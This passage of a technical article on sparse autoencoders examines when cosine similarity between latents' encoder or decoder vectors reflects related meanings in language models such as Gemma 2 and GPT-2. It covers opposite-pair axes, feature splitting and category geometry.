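Templeton, Batson and Henighan proposed an explanation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). In autoencoders of this design, the encoder sum is $\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c})+b$, where $\mathbf{c}$ is the decoder's constant vector. A few of the model's neurons are weakly active throughout the dataset, so their entries in $\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c}$ have nearly the same nonzero value on every input. When training pushes a latent's activation down, it lowers $b$ and also moves $\mathbf{w}$ along $-(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c})$. The part of this change that is the same on every input accumulates and acts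 as a second negative bias.

Most latents have similar weights on these neurons, but useful latents also have large weights elsewhere. The rare latents never developed a useful decoder direction, so their encoder vectors contain little except the accumulated bias. A second training run produced almost the same direction (a cosine of 0.96) because the constant part of the input comes from the model and the data. The shared direction therefore results from the way the sparsity penalty suppressed these latents and doesn't indicate a shared meaning.

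The explanation fits a second result less well. Nanda trained another autoencoder whose weights had to stay perpendicular to the shared direction, and a new cluster of rare latents formed along a different one. This could happen if the first direction captured most, but not all, of the constant part of the input.

### The most aligned and most opposed pairs

An informal study searched all pairs of decoder vectors in two Gemma Scope dictionaries, for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. For each dictionary, it listed the ten pairs with the highest cosines and the ten with the lowest, along with Neuronpedia's machine-written explanations. The table gives some of these pairs, with the explanations shortened.

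| Layer | Decoder cosine | One latent | The other latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | Weather and outdoor conditions | Scientific terms and data analysis |
| 10 | 0.90 | Modal verbs | Java interfaces |
| 20 | 0.92 | Research methods and technologies | Thread handling and user interfaces in code |
| 20 | 0.83 | The word "the" | Repeated uses of "the" |
| 10 | −0.99 | "Great" in phrases or titles | Questions about measurements |
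| 20 | −0.99 | The beginning of a text | Technical jargon and programming terms |

Judging by their explanations, none of the ten most aligned pairs at layer 10 is clearly related. At layer 20, four of the ten are: the two latents for "the", a pair for numbers and two pairs for elements of code. A fifth pair, for "to" and for modal verbs, is arguably related, which brings the total to four or five of the 20 most aligned pairs. None of the 20 most opposed pairs has explanations that describe opposites, and the few pairs whose explanations overlap share only a vague technical vocabulary.

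These cosines are far too large to be due to chance. Something connects the vectors in each pair, and the explanations may fail to describe it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) reports a severe failure of this kind for latent 7541 at layer 12 of the same model. The researchers asked a language model to explain the latent, using five examples from a single text each time. Depending on the text, the explanation was the *Beautiful Creatures* book series, the band Greta Van Fleet or trauma in children. With examples from several texts, the explanations became vague, referring for instance to "specific, named entities". Two explanations of this one latent could therefore look as unrelated as weather and data analysis.

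At layer 10, a latent with the vague explanation "phrases indicating specific points in time or context" appears in three of the ten aligned pairs, and one of its partners appears in a fourth. These five latents cluster in one region of the space, possibly because they share a strong component that has little to do with what their explanations describe. The study doesn't report firing rates or encoder cosines for these pairs, so this explanation is a guess.

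The same study also selected pairs of latents by meaning instead of direction, taking 20 pairs with opposite explanations, such as "happy" and "sad", at each layer. Their average cosine was close to that of random pairs, for both encoder and decoder vectors. In a steering test, adding the "sad" vector while the model answered "How are you?" made eight of 20 replies sadder, as judged by GPT-4o, while subtracting the "happy" vector made only two sadder. The numbers are small, but the results suggest that these two latents do not lie at opposite ends of one axis.

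### Opposite vectors on one axis

Some latents do lie at opposite ends of one axis, although their explanations may not reveal it. Sun and colleagues studied dense latents, which they define as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. To find out whether a dense latent has an opposite, they gave each latent $i$ the score

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\; \cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j),$$

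the largest product of encoder cosine and decoder cosine with any other latent. Most latents that fire on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Neither cosine can exceed 1 in size, so both must be above 0.9 in size and have the same sign. Near-copies would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found that scores close to 1 occurred only when both cosines were close to −1. Two latents that merely correct for each other's interference would not score highly, because their encoder and decoder cosines tend to have opposite signs.

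A sparse autoencoder needs two latents for such an axis because activations cannot be negative. Suppose the model stores a quantity $t$, which can be positive or negative, along the direction $\mathbf{d}$. One latent reads $t$ and writes $\mathbf{d}$, while the other reads $-t$ and writes $-\mathbf{d}$. Together they contribute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t)\,\mathbf{d} + \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)\,(-\mathbf{d}) = t\,\mathbf{d}.$$

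At $t = 3$ the first latent fires at 3, and at $t = -2$ the second fires at 2. A single latent could represent both positive and negative values of $t$ only with an offset. It would fire at $t + B$, and the constant vector would subtract $B\,\mathbf{d}$. If $t$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, $B$ has to be about 3 to cover nearly all values. The single latent would then fire on almost every token, with an average activation of 3, compared with an average total of 0.8 for the pair. With suitable thresholds, both latents in the pair can also be inactive when $t$ is near zero.

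Some pairs of latents are the two halves of one feature but look unrelated or opposed. The two latents never fire together, so their activation similarity and causal similarity are both 0, and adding one decoder vector has roughly the opposite effect of adding the other.

Some of the pairs have roles that Sun and colleagues could identify:

| Layer | Pair | What the two latents respond to |
|---|---|---|
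| 2 | 15089 and 13092 | One fires on words that carry much of the meaning, the other on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in" |
| 12 | 7541 and 2009 | Two competing topics in the current text, such as facts about a casino and the search for a buyer |
| 25 | 14325 and 13748 | Their combined activation tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token |

The pair at layer 12 explains the changing descriptions of latent 7541. In another text, the same two latents separate healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along this axis and had a language model judge whether the continuation was closer to examples of one latent or the other. The judge could not tell in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% of cases when they came from other texts. The axis seems to indicate which topic is active, without either end having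 a fixed meaning, although Sun and colleagues do not rule out a general property that is hard to describe.

These axes appear to come from the model. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder, which learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. They also found opposite pairs in GPT-2 small and in two types of autoencoder.

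The most opposed pairs in the informal study may well be of this kind, since they come from the same collection of dictionaries and their explanations are equally puzzling. Encoder cosines near −1 and high firing rates would support that, but they would not show what the axis represents. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Two separate features that rarely occur together can also end up in opposite directions, as in the small networks with known features.

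### Words that begin with "a"

Related latents can also have cosines near zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* describes a family of latents for words beginning with "a". The median decoder cosine over 231 pairs from this family fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,072. Both dictionaries reconstruct the 3,072-dimensional output of a text-embedding model, and cosines between random directions in that space have a standard deviation of 0.018. A typical pair from this family is therefore no closer in the larger dictionary than two latents picked at random.

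The proposed reason is that smaller dictionaries contain "molecules", decoder vectors that mix several of the model's basic features, which larger dictionaries separate. To illustrate, the study treats latents in the largest dictionary as stand-ins for the basic features and writes latents from smaller dictionaries as combinations of them. In a dictionary of 2,048 latents, the latent for "ab" is 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts "a", and the latent for "ap" is 0.84 parts "ap" and 0.34 parts "a". If the basic features are perpendicular, the shared "a" part adds 0.36 × 0.34, or about 0.12, to the cosine between these two latents.

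The next table gives the share of words with each prefix that a latent detects.

| Dictionary | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Mostly "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" with some "a" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

In the smaller dictionary, the "a" part alone gives the general "a" latent and the "ab" latent a cosine of about 0.33, but the general latent misses three quarters of the words beginning with "ab". In the larger dictionary, the general latent detects nearly all of these words. If the cosine between the two latents there is typical of the family, it is close to 0, so the cosine would be higher in the dictionary where the latents share fewer inputs.

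Even a perfect dictionary would not fix the cosine between a general latent and a specific one. Let $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be perpendicular unit directions for a general and a specific feature, with strengths $z_g$ and $z_s$, and suppose that the specific feature never occurs without the general one. For any $\lambda \geq 0$,

$$z_g\,\mathbf{g} + z_s\,\mathbf{s} = (z_g + \lambda z_s)\,\mathbf{g} + z_s\,(\mathbf{s} - \lambda\,\mathbf{g}).$$

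Two latents can implement either side of this equation. In both cases they fire on the same inputs and reconstruct them exactly, but on the right-hand side their decoder cosine is $-\lambda/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, which is 0 for $\lambda = 0$ and −0.71 for $\lambda = 1$. Absorption would instead give a positive cosine between a general and a specific latent, so even the sign of the cosine depends on which solution training finds.

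The theory offers a different explanation for why Templeton and colleagues found San Francisco latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent. These latents would be close because each still contains a common component for the region. If so, much of that closeness should disappear in a dictionary with enough latents and a looser sparsity limit.

The evidence for this prediction is limited. The study used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, rather than the residual stream of a model that generates text. The larger dictionary was also allowed 128 active latents per input and the smaller one only 64, so the fall from 0.144 to 0.008 cannot be attributed to size alone. The "a" feature stopped splitting in small dictionaries when they were allowed as many active latents as the largest ones, which suggests that the sparsity limit caused the splitting.

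### Categories and their members

A theory of how models represent categories also predicts right angles between related vectors, but one has to be careful about which vectors. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from what a vector for "animal" ought to do. Adding it should make every animal word more likely as the next token, without changing the odds of "dog" against "eagle". The animal vector $\mathbf{a}$ must therefore have the same dot product with the output vectors of all animal words. For any two of them, with output vectors $\mathbf{g}_1$ and $\mathbf{g}_2$,

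$$\mathbf{a}\cdot(\mathbf{g}_1-\mathbf{g}_2) = 0.$$

From this, Park and colleagues prove that a category's vector is perpendicular to the difference between two of its members' vectors, and to the difference between a member's vector and the category's vector. Perpendicular here means that the causal inner product from the previous section is zero. They tested the predictions on Google's Gemma with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by category.

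Under the theorem, the vector for "dog" is the vector for "mammal" plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes dogs, so the two vectors have a positive cosine. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72 for such pairs, and a cosine near 0 between the category and the distinguishing part. The table shows what these values imply if the distinguishing parts for dogs and cats are equally long and perpendicular to each other.

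| First vector | Second vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal | Dog | 0.72 |
| Dog | Cat | 0.52 |
| Mammal | What distinguishes dogs | 0 |
| What distinguishes dogs | What distinguishes cats | 0 |

A sparse autoencoder's "dog" latent could learn the whole vector for dogs or only the part that distinguishes them from other mammals. If the latent fires alone on dogs, it has to supply the whole vector, and its cosine with a "mammal" latent is 0.72. If the "mammal" latent also fires, the "dog" latent needs to supply only the distinguishing part, and the cosine is 0. An explanation based on the "dog" latent's strongest examples would probably be "dogs" in both cases.

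*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, argues that the measured right angles arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces and appear even where they should not. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every word has a unit vector perpendicular to all the others, so that the vectors contain no information about meaning, and a category is represented by the average of its $n$ word vectors. The squared length of that average is $1/n$. Its dot product with the average of any smaller group of words from the category is also $1/n$, so the difference between the two averages is exactly perpendicular to the category's vector. This happens because the smaller group's words also belong to the category. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than an average, so the calculation shows that their results could have a similar problem,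 but not that they do.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applied their estimate to vectors derived only from word co-occurrence and found the same right angles between categories and distinguishing parts. Pairing concepts with the wrong categories removed this pattern. That control does not answer the critique, because wrong pairings would also remove the pattern from the meaningless vectors above, since the smaller group's words would no longer belong to the category. For interpreting latents, the dispute matters less than the table, which shows that a cosine near 0 does not rule out that one latent represents a category and the other a member of it.

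### A nearest neighbour at 0.3

Leask and colleagues give an example of a latent with no counterpart in a smaller dictionary. It responds to the phrase "make sure" and comes from their dictionary of 1,536 latents for GPT-2 small. The closest latents in the dictionary of 768 have a decoder cosine of only about 0.3 with it. One such neighbour's direction can reproduce at most 0.3², or 9%, of the squared length of the "make sure" vector. Three neighbours at 0.3 could reproduce only 27% if they were perpendicular to one another.

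The reconstruction errors confirm that the smaller dictionary lacks something. Leask and colleagues found that the larger dictionary's mean squared error was 2.52 on inputs where the "make sure" latent fires and 2.23 on other inputs. The smaller dictionary's error was 3.29 on the inputs where the latent fires and 2.70 on the others. Both dictionaries do worse when the latent fires, so those inputs must be harder in general, but the smaller dictionary's error rises by about twice as much. The average over all 657 latents without a close match showed a similar pattern.

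A list of nearest latents would still show these neighbours in the same format as a pair with a cosine of 0.99. Yet the "a" latents in the dictionary of 32,768 are certainly related, and their median cosine is only half of 0.3. The two dictionaries belong to different models, so their cosines are not directly comparable, but no single cut-off would classify both cases correctly.

### What selected cases can establish

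Nanda's rare latents show that latents with nearly equal encoder vectors don't always represent the same thing, and the letter latents show that related latents don't always have similar decoder vectors. These cases don't show how often such exceptions occur.

The way these cases were selected limits what they can show about how often the cosine misleads. The informal study took the ten most aligned pairs from each dictionary. If these are the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 latents, which seems likely from the latents' numbering, each list covers ten of about 134 million pairs. The failure rate among those ten is weak evidence about pairs with a cosine of 0.7, and it differed between the two layers, with no clearly related pairs in one list and four in the other. The results are compatible with the positive correlation between decoder cosine and explanation similarity that Zhang and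 Wang found in most dictionaries.

The letter latents were selected by what they detect, so they show which cosines occur among related pairs, $P(c \mid R)$, for one family of latents. The extreme pairs are instead evidence about what fraction of pairs with a given cosine are related, $P(R \mid c)$.

Estimating a failure rate requires a random sample of pairs from a stated range of cosines. If 30 such pairs contained no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.
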